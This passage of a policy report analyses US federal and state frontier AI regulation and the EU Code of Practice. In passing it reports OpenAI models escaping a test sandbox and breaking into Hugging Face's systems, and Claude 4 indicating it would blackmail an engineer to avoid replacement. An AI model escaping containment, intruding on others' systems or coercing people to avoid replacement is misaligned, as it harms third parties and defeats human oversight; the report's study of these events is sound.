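OMB also removed the words "equity" and "bias" altogether. Biden's memo had told agencies to reduce harmful bias whether or not it was illegal, while the new memo refers only to possible violations of existing law. Friedler and Selbst concede that OMB might have made some of these cuts just to tidy up after merging the two categories, but they think OMB probably meant to weaken the protections against discrimination.

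Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about both memoranda and even finds that some requirements became stricter. Agencies must now publish their waivers, and under the memo on buying AI, a vendor needs an agency's express permission before it can use government data that is not public to train its commercial models. But OMB moved the compliance deadline from December 2024 to April 2026. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, a White House fact sheet recast the Chief AI Officers as "change agents and AI advocates". An official whose job is to promote AI may be slower to switch off a system that fails its tests, so the same rule could work differently in practice.

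Why did so much of the text survive? Part of the answer is that Congress had required guidance of this kind in 2020 and again in 2022, so OMB could not withdraw the old memo and leave a gap. That explains why a memo exists, but not why it has this content. The specific instruction to write minimum practices came from Executive Order 14110, and OMB kept the practices after the instruction had gone. Friedler and Selbst argue that the government needs documents like this simply to function, which is a case for their usefulness. (Friedler worked on the Biden memo, so she has some reason to see its legacy in the replacement, though the matching clauses are there for anyone to check.)

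Brookings comes closer to a lock-in argument, noting that continuity protects what agencies have already invested in hiring AI experts, setting up oversight and cataloguing their systems. At least 57 agencies had appointed Chief AI Officers by July 2024, and a memo with a different structure would have wasted some of that work, though Brookings does not estimate how much. OMB also readily removed the notice and opt-out rights, which suggests that it kept what it found useful and cut what it disliked, as one would expect if changing course was easy.

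### From AISI to CAISI

AISI was a harder case for the administration than the memoranda because Biden's Commerce Department had created it and its name included "safety". The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), dated 3 June, renamed the institute and expanded its list of tasks, though Lutnick could have closed it by announcement.

CAISI kept the core of AISI's job. ANSI's *Supporting AI Safety, U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements* (2024) describes the 2024 agreements, which gave AISI access to new models and provided for joint research on measuring capabilities and risks and reducing those risks. Lutnick kept voluntary agreements among CAISI's tasks and told it to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security.

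The range of risks was narrower. Lutnick asked CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Biden's order had also covered nuclear and radiological weapons, self-replication and the evasion of human control. "Such as" leaves room for these, but "demonstrable" makes it harder to include the risk of losing control of an AI system, which in mid-2025 was still largely a matter of prediction and laboratory experiments. The statement uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name.

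Most of the additions concern other countries. CAISI would assess adversaries' AI systems, look for backdoors and covert foreign influence in them, and track how widely other countries' systems were spreading. It would also represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Foreign officials may distrust a testing body that also lobbies against their rules.

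Lutnick's announcement removed no legal duty, because AISI had only offered voluntary agreements and advice. He nevertheless presented the change as a release from control, complaining that officials had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security.

*Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a House Science Committee hearing charter from January 2026, notes that the committee passed a bill in 2024 that would authorize a similar centre. The bill had apparently not become law by then, so CAISI continued to exist at the discretion of the commerce secretary. It probably survived because Lutnick wanted a body that could test models for weapons risks and compare American systems with Chinese ones, and Commerce already had one.

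### The agreements, the guidance and the tests

On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST added that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect Lutnick's directions and the Action Plan. MeriTalk identifies those as the August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST did not explain which terms had changed, so the revisions might have been anything from cosmetic edits to a different set of tests.

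According to the announcement, CAISI tests models before and after release. Developers often provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards so that testers can see what the underlying model is capable of, including things it would normally refuse to do. Experts from across the government can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group on AI and national security that AISI set up in 2024. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which goes beyond the unclassified work in Lutnick's statement.

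CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations averages about two a month if the count starts with the first agreements in August 2024. But NIST gave only a running total, which doesn't show whether the work slowed down in 2025. The new agreements came a month after Anthropic announced Mythos, when several officials had changed their minds about AI risk, so they are better evidence that the work expanded in 2026 than that it continued steadily through 2025. For more than fifteen months after the revocation, Anthropic and OpenAI appear to have been the only developers with announced agreements.

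Budget and staff figures would show whether CAISI kept its capacity, but neither Lutnick's statement nor NIST's announcement includes any. The other evidence is limited. In July 2025 the White House was urging CAISI and other agencies to recruit leading AI researchers, and in May 2026 MeriTalk described CAISI's director, Chris Fall, as newly appointed. Those facts are compatible with Saif Khan's charge that the administration hired no experts and made no preparations before Mythos, but they are also compatible with a growing office. The 40 evaluations count against the strongest version of his charge, because they required people to carry them out.

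NIST's guidance on misuse made less progress. AISI released a second draft on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump revoked Biden's order, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025). NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* presents the draft as voluntary best practices, and the draft took its key term from the order. NIST accepted comments until 15 March, nearly eight weeks after the revocation. *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024), a company blog post with a later update, describes the guide as still an active initiative in August 2025. If that is right, officials had neither finished nor withdrawn the draft seven months after the revocation, apparently through neglect rather than a deliberate decision.

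The delay mattered less than it would have under Biden's order, which tied part of the reporting duty to official guidance on testing. With that duty gone, the guidance would be only advisory, even when finished.

CAISI has also published some of its work. The Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, lists several examples in its audit *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026): evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's cyber capabilities done jointly with the UK's AI Security Institute. The Wilson Center takes these as proof of "an operating evaluation function rather than a single report", but adds that the public record does not yet show how agencies use the findings, for instance when they buy software or protect critical infrastructure.

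All three models are Chinese, and CAISI had not announced an agreement with any of the companies that made them. The reports therefore fit the task Lutnick added, assessing adversaries' systems, more than the one he inherited. They do show that the federal government still had people who could test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities, and that cooperation with the British institute continued after the name change.

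### The Action Plan and its first year

On 23 July, the White House published the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), which Trump had ordered in January. In it, his advisers credit him with rescinding an order that "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". The word "foreshadowed" is accurate, since no such regime had come into force.

The advisers still worried about some of the same dangers. They warned that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", and named cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. They wanted CAISI to lead evaluations of frontier models in partnership with developers, and to keep its tests up to date with help from national security agencies. They reasoned that American models were ahead, so any dangers testers found in them would probably appear later in foreign adversaries' models.

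This is close to the argument BIS used for its reporting rule in 2024, so officials treated frontier AI as a matter of national security under both presidents. Trump's hostility to diversity and equity programmes led to substantial changes in the OMB memoranda, but frontier AI policy contained little on those subjects for him to remove.

The White House also admitted that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood". Engineers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer, which makes its behaviour hard to predict and limits its use in defence. The plan calls on the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, to start a programme with CAISI and the National Science Foundation on interpretability (understanding how AI systems work), control, and robustness against attack. The House Science Committee's charter describes "AI control"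 as ensuring that systems remain under human control. Biden's order had named the loss of human control as a danger. Lutnick did not include it in his examples in June, but seven weeks later the plan made it a subject for research.

Charlie Bullock (2025) welcomed these passages in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* on the day the plan was published. He works at the Institute for Law & AI, a research group that favours careful regulation of frontier models. He put government evaluations first among the plan's ten best features, but cautioned that the plan's value would depend on what agencies did with it.

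The plan addresses its recommendations almost entirely to federal agencies. It sets no compute threshold, requires no reports on training runs and does not ask developers to publish safety frameworks. It lets developers decide whether to release a model's weights openly. It also directs NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its framework for managing AI risk.

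In one area, the White House asked for stricter rules than Biden's officials had. A 2024 framework requires federally funded life scientists to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that attest to screening their orders, to keep people from ordering the makings of a dangerous pathogen. The plan called for enforcement instead of voluntary attestation. By August 2026, according to the Wilson Center, the government had not published a replacement with such enforcement, so the 2024 framework still applied.

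The same audit covers all 103 of the plan's recommendations as of 27 August 2026. It found that the administration had completed a public administrative output for seven and partly implemented 54, so about three in five had led to something outsiders could see. Nine were still in progress, and the Wilson Center could not verify the other 33 from public information.

These figures measure activity better than results. Most of the evidence is guidance, requests for information, task forces and funding announcements. The Wilson Center notes that the record is strongest where a department could satisfy a recommendation by issuing a document. Many of the 103 items concern power grids, data centres and job training, which are irrelevant to the template. The record on testing frontier models is better than average. The Wilson Center names CAISI's evaluations, together with two presidential memoranda,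 as the strongest public evidence of progress on national security.

### What remained of the template

The table below shows where each part stood in federal policy after these changes. "Never in force" means that the federal government had never made that part a working requirement, whatever companies or states did on their own.

| Part of the template | Federal position | What happened |
|---|---|---|
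| Threshold for coverage | Dropped | The 10^26 figure lapsed with the order, and the Action Plan put nothing in its place |
| List of severe risks | Narrowed | Lutnick named cyber, biological and chemical risks; the Action Plan added nuclear and radiological weapons but treated human control as a research subject |
| Tests by the developer | Never in force | Biden's order did not plainly require them, and NIST's misuse guidance was voluntary and unfinished |
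| Published safety framework | Never in force | Neither Biden's order nor the Action Plan asked for one |
| Reports to government | Dropped | The duty ended on 20 January 2025, before quarterly reporting had begun |
| Government testing by agreement | Kept | CAISI took over AISI's agreements and later renegotiated them |

On balance, this favours the view that there was little departure to test. Government testing was the only part of the template running as a regular programme when Trump took office, and it continued. The government had never adopted the other two parts, so it could not abandon them. Rumman Chowdhury described the 2026 measures as a "180", which fits what officials had been saying about AI regulation better than what CAISI had been doing.

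The threshold and the reports are exceptions, and they support the claim that nothing was locked in. Trump ended both by signing an order, though quarterly reporting had not begun and there was little to undo.

The federal record is the weakest evidence for lock-in. If the template had been hard to leave, we would expect officials to have had trouble cutting its main parts. They dropped the compulsory parts without visible difficulty and kept a voluntary one, CAISI, that they could have ended just as easily. They kept it for their own reasons, mainly weapons risks and competition with China, so its survival is poor evidence that earlier adoption constrained them.

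The word "kept" in the last row of the table overstates what survived, because testing agreements are no substitute for a reporting duty. Biden's order applied to every company above the threshold, but CAISI's agreements covered only companies that chose to sign. Until May 2026, only two were publicly known to have signed, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI were not among them. CAISI could examine the models that developers brought to it, but the order no longer required any other company to disclose that it was training a more powerful one.

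## Why California and New York passed frontier AI laws

The 10^26 threshold disappeared from federal policy in January 2025, but California put it into law that September and New York did the same in December. Legislators may have copied an existing template, or they may have acted because the federal government had stopped acting. The wording of the laws would be evidence of copying, and their timing would be evidence of a response to the federal retreat, because states had less reason to act while Biden's order was in force.

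### California's first attempt

The federal retreat does not explain the timing well, because California's legislature had already passed a frontier AI bill in 2024, while the order was still in force. That bill, SB 1047 by state senator Scott Wiener, was much stricter than anything Biden had required. It covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill that later replaced it.

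Under SB 1047, a developer would have needed a safety protocol and the ability to shut the whole system down before it began training. It would have had to hire an outside auditor, and it could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Companies that rented out computing clusters would have had to check whether a customer meant to train a model covered by the bill. A new state board would have updated the definition of a covered model and set standards for audits. Fines for causing serious harm could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for a repeat offence.

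The threshold came from Biden's order, and the check on customers of computing clusters resembles the rule the order told Commerce to propose for foreign customers of cloud companies. The shutdown requirement, the audits and the ban on dangerous releases went further than the order.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. But he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. Newsom was citing federal inaction as a reason for a state law four months before Trump revoked the order.

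Newsom's veto message also partly supports the opposite view. He cited the US AI Safety Institute, which was then writing guidance on national security risks, as an example of the evidence-based work he wanted regulation to rest on. A governor could more easily put off a law while federal experts were preparing guidance than after their work had stalled.

### How SB 53 took shape

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. Its final report, in June 2025, focused on transparency. The group compared AI developers to tobacco companies, which knew that smoking caused cancer and concealed it, and argued that developers should have to disclose what they know about their models' risks. It also recommended reporting of serious incidents, whistleblower protections and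 independent evaluation.

The group warned against relying on any single threshold to decide which models to cover. It pointed to the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, poses systemic risk, but lets regulators consider other criteria. The group also advised against thresholds based on a company's size, because small firms such as China's DeepSeek can build powerful models.

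Wiener's second bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, followed the working group's advice on disclosure much more closely than its advice on coverage. The group had advised against both of the tests the law uses to decide who must comply, which are training compute and developer revenue. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", the same phrase the order used. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers of such models whose revenue exceeded $500 million the year before.

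California requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what protections they apply, how they secure unreleased model weights and how they respond to incidents. The framework must also cover models that only the company's staff use. California does not set a standard for any of this, but developers must follow their own frameworks. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer that breaks its framework now risks a fine, whereas under the voluntary system it risked only embarrassment.

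The developer must also publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising its risk assessments and any role outsiders played in them. A system card, the technical document leading companies already release with their models, can serve as this report. Developers above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold need only publish basic facts such as the release date and intended uses.

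The law requires two kinds of reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, and if lives are in imminent danger, they must also tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months unless they propose another reasonable schedule. These summaries are the law's closest equivalent to the quarterly reports that BIS proposed in 2024, but the BIS reports would also have covered current and planned training runs, which California does not require developers to disclose to the office.

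The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026) reported that in February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law over its GPT-5.3 Codex model, and that OpenAI denied the accusation.

SB 53 was stricter until shortly before it passed. Amendments made on 5 September 2025 removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and lowered the maximum fine, which had been $10 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers and limited some types of reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm.

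That last change mattered within a year, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI did not have to report this to the state because nobody had died or been injured and the damage was not catastrophic. The law also exempts the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

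California relied on older law when it sued OpenAI over the attack that November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes in its heading and alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If so, the state's incident-reporting system was not capturing the type of event that most worried its attorney general.

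### New York adopts California's text

New York's legislature designed its own bill first. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act passed the state senate almost unanimously on 12 June 2025, days before the California working group published its final report and three months before SB 53 passed. Andrews reported the vote in *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, while Congress was considering whether to block state AI laws altogether.

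The original RAISE Act borrowed from California's vetoed SB 1047. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), it covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, the same thresholds as SB 1047. It also covered some cheaper models made by distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Its maximum fines were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the same as SB 1047 would have allowed for a model at its cost threshold. An early version required outside audits, and another clause would have barred developers from deploying models that posed too high a risk.

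Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, but only after lawmakers agreed to rewrite it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

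The amendments replace the original article of New York's law. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lists ten subjects that a developer's framework must address, and they match California's ten in content and order. The two states also define catastrophic risk almost identically, with the same threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. New York replaced its cost tests and its clause on distilled models with California's revenue threshold.

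New York changed parts of California's law. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law and can write rules, and large developers will pay its costs. These developers must also file a statement every two years that names their main owners. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* prohibits a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current statement. This is a registration requirement, which neither California nor Biden had imposed, though the office does not have to approve the model.

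| Part | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Biden's order |
| Company size | Revenue above $500 million | Same | California's legislature |
| Severe risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes without human oversight; evading control | Same | Close to the order's examples, with serious crimes added |
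| Safety framework | Publish and follow | Same | Company practice, with a new legal duty to comply |
| Report on each new model | Required; a system card is enough | Same | Company practice |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State bills and California's working group |
| Internal-use risk summaries | Every three months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts | State legislation, with some resemblance to the order's reporting duty |
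| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | State legislation |

New York's legislature acknowledged that it drew on the companies' own practices. It wrote in its findings that major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all of them disclosed enough. The legislature did not mention Biden's order or its revocation in any of the ten findings.

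### How much the federal retreat mattered

The two laws copy extensively from the order and from company documents, and one state also copied from the other. The case that they were a response to Washington depends more on what supporters said at the time than on the laws' wording.

Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, wrote that SB 53 "fills a void Congress has left open". Anthropic made a similar point to the California legislature. It would have preferred a federal law to a patchwork of state ones, but argued that advances in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". (Singer was a lead writer of the working group's report, so he was assessing a law that drew on his own recommendations.)

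Both statements are about the lack of a federal statute, and there was none under Biden either. The central duty in both state laws, publishing a safety framework, would have been new even if Trump had kept the order in place. The revocation may have made the gap more visible and given governors a better reason to sign. But California's legislature had already passed a tougher bill while the order was in force, and Newsom had promised to return to the subject when he vetoed it. California would probably have passed something like SB 53 anyway.

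Fear of the technology also played a part. The Assembly committee cited an experiment in which Claude 4, told that an engineer would soon replace it, indicated that it would blackmail him. It also cited a classroom exercise at MIT in which chatbots suggested four potential pandemic pathogens to students within an hour. According to CSIS, SB 53 was the first of the state bills it studied to cover loss of control. Biden's 2023 order had included this risk, but by 2025 legislators could also cite experiments, so it is hard to tell whether their concern came from the order or from the evidence.

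The California and New York laws also let each state accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own, as long as the federal standard is about as strict or stricter. This suggests that legislators were not trying to make their reporting systems hard to replace.

### The laws of 2026

Illinois became the third state to enact a frontier AI law on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Apart from the audits, the three laws are "very similar" in scope and substance, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit requirements start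 a year later.

Lawyers disagree about how consistent the three laws are. Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them "substantially harmonized" and argues that they set a national standard in practice, since developers will offer the same models in these states as everywhere else. Dougherty (2026), reporting for Capitol News Illinois, cites lawmakers' estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market.

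CSIS reports that Virginia and Connecticut enacted a different kind of law in 2026, based on independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that check AI developers' work. Bills closer to California's law were still pending in Massachusetts and Michigan in mid-2026.

### Lock-in or developer influence

Caroli and Mehta's CSIS comparison is the broadest evidence on why the laws look alike. It covers nine documents up to June 2026. Six are state bills: SB 1047, SB 53, the RAISE Act, and one each from Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts. The other three are the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the Seoul commitments and a proposal Anthropic wrote for legislators.

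Researchers found the same four measures in all the documents they compared. Developers must write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess their models' risks and take steps to reduce them. Nearly all the documents also call for protecting model weights. The documents differ more on which models and harms to cover, and the EU covers more of both than any American state.

Most of the stricter American provisions failed, including the shutdown requirement. New York dropped its proposed ban on deploying high-risk models. California added mandatory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. Leading companies already followed most of the provisions that became law, at least on paper.

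The "lock-in effect" that Caroli and Mehta suggest does not fit the timing well, because the pattern is older than SB 53. The shutdown requirement, mandatory audits and the ban on dangerous releases all failed with SB 1047 in 2024, when no state had a frontier law to be locked into. Industry opposed both bills. KQED reports that Wiener had to soften the second to overcome that opposition, and Wiener recalls working with Newsom on something "that he would sign".

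The differences that survived in New York's law also suggest influence. If legislators had mainly wanted to spare developers the cost of following two sets of rules, the separate incident deadline would have been an obvious provision to remove, because it forces companies to run two procedures for the same event. New York kept it and added fees and a registration duty, but dropped the heavier burdens, including the much larger fines and the power to keep a model off the market.

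Developers had influence over SB 53, but the industry was divided and did not get everything it wanted. Anthropic supported the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed it unless legislators amended it further. Even after the September cuts, they complained that a company could pay $1 million for a paperwork error. They also objected that the revenue threshold let small developers of dangerous models avoid the rules. The largest AI companies could accept the law more easily than the trade groups could, which makes sense if those companies already published frameworks.

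Illinois is a harder case for both explanations. California dropped mandatory audits in September 2025, and New York also removed them from its bill. But *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate* (Varona, 2026) reports that the Illinois House voted for them unanimously in May 2026. A strongly locked-in template should have discouraged a third state from adding an expensive requirement of its own. Influence can explain the vote only if the developers had changed their minds, which they may have done. The news digest *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI* (Particle News) lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the bill's supporters and trade groups among its critics. Legislators may also simply have become more worried, since the vote came weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos.

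Yet Illinois built on California's SB 53 instead of starting again. Illinois's auditors check whether developers comply with duties that California had already defined, and such an audit needs a published framework to check against. SB 53 therefore created path dependence by shaping what the next state found easy to do. It did not create lock-in in the strict sense, because departing from it was not prohibitively difficult.

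The 10^26 compute threshold seemed the best candidate for lock-in because it fits its purpose poorly, and it proved durable. Legislators repeatedly changed the tests around it, from $100 million in training costs to $100 million in revenue and then $500 million, but the compute figure is the same in SB 1047, SB 53 and both versions of the RAISE Act. Legislators kept it despite Newsom's criticism of laws based on size and cost and his working group's warning about single thresholds.

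It may also have missed important models. CSIS, using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, counted only three models above 10^26 in May 2026: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About fifteen more fell between 10^25 and 10^26, where EU rules would cover them. By that count, SB 53 would have covered no model from Anthropic, whose Mythos model had just alarmed Washington. The count is probably too low, since it relies on outside estimates and Anthropic told California's legislature that SB 53 would govern its systems. Singer and Phillips-Robins also expected other major developers to pass 10^26 soon.

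Even so, the 10^26 figure was easy to keep and would be easy to change. Commerce never began the quarterly reporting that would have made companies build procedures around it, and companies' own frameworks are organised around dangerous capabilities, not the size of training runs. Michigan's bill uses a spending threshold instead of a compute threshold. Convenience is enough to explain why California and New York kept the figure. The California Department of Technology must recommend every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions. If it finds that 10^26 misses dangerous models, and developers resist changing the figure because they have built systems around it, the case for lock-in will be stronger.

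### Federal attempts to undo the state laws

The White House and its allies in Congress have tried to prevent or remove such laws since before SB 53 passed. House Republicans included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the 2025 budget bill, but the Senate rejected the moratorium in July. Later that month, the Action Plan proposed steering federal AI funding away from states with burdensome rules and having the Federal Communications Commission examine whether state AI laws interfered with its work.

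In December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It called for a task force to sue states over their AI laws and for possible limits on federal funding to states with "onerous" AI laws. The Commerce Department had until 11 March 2026 to publish a list of onerous laws and refer them to the task force. *U.S. Justice Department Forms AI Litigation Task Force to Challenge State Laws* (Werner, 2026) reports that the attorney general announced the task force in a 9 January memorandum.

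A president cannot cancel a state law the way Trump cancelled Biden's order. According to JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, the Commerce Department must identify a law and refer it, the Justice Department must sue, and a court must block the law. Until then, companies still have to comply. Congress could override state laws directly, and in March 2026 the White House asked it to override existing and future state AI laws as part of a light national framework.

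Colorado's SB24-205, the only state law that Trump's December order named, requires those who develop or use certain AI systems to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case later that month. This appeared to be the government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*. The department did not tell Axios whether the suit was part of the task force's work (*Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026).

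The government argues that Colorado violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by compelling companies to discriminate by race, sex and religion, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. That argument would be difficult to use against frontier safety laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which require developers to describe how they handle the risks of weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

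A challenge based on free speech or trade secrets might fit better, since both laws compel companies to publish information. xAI has tried this approach in a private suit against a different California law, which makes generative AI developers disclose what data they train on. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company calling that law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". According to The American Bazaar, a federal judge refused to suspend the law in early 2026, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The trade-secret objection is weaker against SB 53, which lets companies redact trade secrets.

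These cases did not change the frontier safety laws. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, Hochul signed the RAISE amendments after the task force formed, and Pritzker signed the Illinois law despite the threat to funding. In July, Davis Wright Tremaine still described the three laws as the standard developers would have to meet.

We can infer little about switching costs from the state laws' survival. To override the laws, federal officials needed a majority in Congress or a victory in court, and they would have needed one even if the laws had been new and nobody had spent anything on complying with them. California's legislature, by contrast, could repeal SB 53 with an ordinary vote. The administration may also have had limited reason to attack these particular laws. Caroli and Mehta note that they largely serve the Action Plan's aims on cyberattacks and weapons, and Trump's advisers had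 complained most strongly about rules on discrimination.

By June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had released a draft bill that would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the bill would also stop states from making or enforcing laws aimed at AI model development for three years. Developers would keep many of the same duties they have under the California and New York laws, but the two states would lose control of those laws.

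## Whether the European Union's rules depended on American policy

Congress could override the frontier AI laws in California and New York, but it has no power over the European Union's AI Act. The Act governs many uses of AI, and one chapter sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, including American companies that offer them in Europe. If that chapter had depended on the US government's support, it would probably have weakened after January 2025.

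### A law that predates the revocation

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, while Biden's order was still in effect. The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), legislators set the initial threshold at 10^25 operations to capture the most advanced models. CSIS found that they used Biden's figure as a benchmark, but they did not copy it.

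Only the EU's own institutions can amend the AI Act, so Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 had no effect on it. A legislature can also keep an idea it borrowed from another country after that country drops it. The Act's survival is therefore weak evidence that the EU was locked in to an American template.

The details were more exposed to American influence. The Act states developers' duties in general terms, and the Commission appointed independent experts to spell them out in a Code of Practice, which it published on 10 July 2025. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts responsible for that chapter say they were appointed nine months before publication, or about October 2024. The US administration therefore changed while the experts were working on the Code.

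The rest of the timetable was already law. Developers had to meet the duties for new models from 2 August 2025, and the Commission could begin enforcing them a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

### What the Code asks of developers

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a cycle for developers to follow. A developer identifies a model's systemic risks, analyses each one using tests and other evidence, and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, the developer adds safeguards and repeats the process.

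Developers must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation, which means using AI to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Biden's order covered the first three in some form but did not name mass manipulation among its examples.

For each of the four risks, the developer defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. It describes the safeguards each tier would require and estimates when it will have a model that passes the highest tier reached so far. The developer may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable, with a margin for error. California and New York have no such rule, and New York dropped a ban on dangerous releases to get its law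 signed. Each developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk but has to justify them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies.

Developers must normally send the AI Office a report on each model by the time of release, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The report explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable and gives all the relevant test results, with at least five random samples from each test. It also describes in broad terms how the developer plans to improve the model over the next six months. BIS had wanted American companies to report the training runs they planned for the next six months, so the EU has asked for some of the advance information that the United States gave up seeking.

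The Code also requires developers to protect their models against insiders and against outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. Developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. These deadlines differ from California's and New York's, so a company operating in all three places needs separate procedures for the same event. This makes it hard to argue that the template persisted because a common form was valuable.

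In some respects the Code is weaker than California's law. It requires developers to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. The Code also doesn't cover models that a company uses purely for its own research, because the Act regulates only models on the European market, as Henry Papadatos points out in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025).

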